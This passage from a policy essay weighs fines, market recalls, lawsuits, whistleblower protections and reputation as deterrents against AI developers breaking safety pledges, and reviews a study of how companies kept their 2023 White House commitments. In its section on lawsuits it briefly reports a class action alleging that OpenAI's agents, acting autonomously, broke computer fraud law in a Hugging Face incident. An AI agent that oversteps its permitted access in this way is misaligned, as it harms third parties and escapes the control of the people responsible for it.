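| $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.8% | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 17% | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| $500 million | €15 million | Even 100% is too low | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |

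SB 53's fines alone would deter this breach only if it involved more than 100 separate violations and the state were certain to impose the full fine for each. The fines are better suited to deterring lapses that gain a developer little, such as publishing a report late.

The European figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, the chance of punishment would have to be 8 per cent to deter the largest developer, and no chance would be high enough to deter the one with revenue of $20 billion. A breach worth $1 billion instead of $100 million would also raise the required chance tenfold.

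A fine tied to revenue is also poorly suited to AI developers, because much of their value comes from expected future earnings. According to Görgen, Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. For a developer worth $2 trillion with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be 0.03 per cent of its value. If a breach helped the developer reach the market first and raised its value by more than that, its owners would gain even if the Commission were certain to catch the breach.

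### Costs beyond the fine

The Commission's strongest threat is to close the market. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). If the developer with revenue of $20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU, three months off the market would cost it $1.25 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine. Together, the two penalties would reduce the necessary chance of punishment from 17 to about 5 per cent. But developers may doubt the threat, because a recall would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model.

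Lawsuits can cost more than California's fines. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but victims can sue under other laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action in California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability by saying its agents acted autonomously. If courts agree, companies will have a stronger reason to control their agents, whatever pledges they have signed. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

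Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection without changing the penalty. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident, so people inside the company knew of a weakness that regulators did not know about. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees in certain safety jobs who report a serious danger or a violation. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but does not list outside evaluators, so it may not protect an employee who speaks frankly to METR. In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels but did not say when these would open.

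A company that breaks a pledge with no penalty mainly risks its reputation, and the size of that risk depends heavily on who learns of the breach. Suppose a broken promise would cost a company $500 million in lost business if it became public. If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss is $50 million, too little to deter a breach worth $100 million. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is $150 million, which is enough. Publishing the auditors' conclusions might therefore do more to get companies to keep the White House commitment than a modest fine would.

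### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and protect unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

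Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on its publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

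The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could score well by publishing an impressive security policy that it ignored, and would score zero if it guarded its weights well but said nothing about it. The low figure for weights is especially hard to interpret, because companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

A company's silence about how it protects its model weights can tell an observer little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, and 40 per cent of those publish convincing details, as do 10 per cent of the rest. A company that publishes details then has an 80 per cent chance of protecting its weights well. A silent company has a 40 per cent chance, not far below the 50 per cent that an observer would have assumed before knowing whether it published.

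In economic theory, a company's silence should reveal more than it does here. If companies could prove their quality at no cost, the best would do so, and customers would think less of those that stayed silent. The best of the silent companies would then have a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst said nothing. With model weights, this process stops early because disclosure can help attackers and outsiders cannot easily check what a company tells them.

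Public documents are better evidence of whether a company released a model without the report it had promised, quietly dropped a test between versions of its framework, or had an incident that contradicts an earlier assurance. They seldom show how thorough a test was. SB 53 helps a little by making it illegal for developers to publish materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company to prove such a case.

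The study also cannot show how much the 2023 commitments changed company behavior, because it scored only companies that had signed, and some of them would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies show how they meet their commitments in a form that outsiders can verify. The White House commitment of 2026 is an improvement because it calls for outside auditors, but it does not require anyone to publish their findings.

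### The case for voluntary commitments

Pledges are much faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. The six companies at the White House agreed to a two-page text while Congress was deadlocked. Speed matters when the technology changes quickly. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described an earlier congressional AI task force's proposals as "rendered obsolete" by technological progress. A statute based on them might have been out of date as well.

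A pledge can also work without penalties if companies mainly fear being left behind, because a joint public promise may assure each of them that its rivals will test too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". If companies also want to be first, the promise doesn't give them that assurance, because each could gain by breaking it and would face no penalty.

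The best argument for pledges may be that legislators can later turn them into law. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California made frameworks compulsory for large developers. It also required these developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, the area where companies had scored worst in the study of the 2023 commitments. By then companies had experience writing frameworks, so lawmakers had examples to copy and the law was cheaper to obey. A company that already keeps a pledge also has a reason to support a law that makes its rivals do the same.

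The White House text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the commitment was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. But a pledge can also weaken demand for a law by making the law look unnecessary. Görgen sees the commitment this way, as the moment when self-regulation became government policy.

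Since July 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to Görgen. One of its planned tasks is to define how companies should report incidents. If it sets clear definitions and deadlines, legislators could adopt them, as California did with frameworks. But governments will still have to learn about break-ins from blog posts if companies report only to one another.
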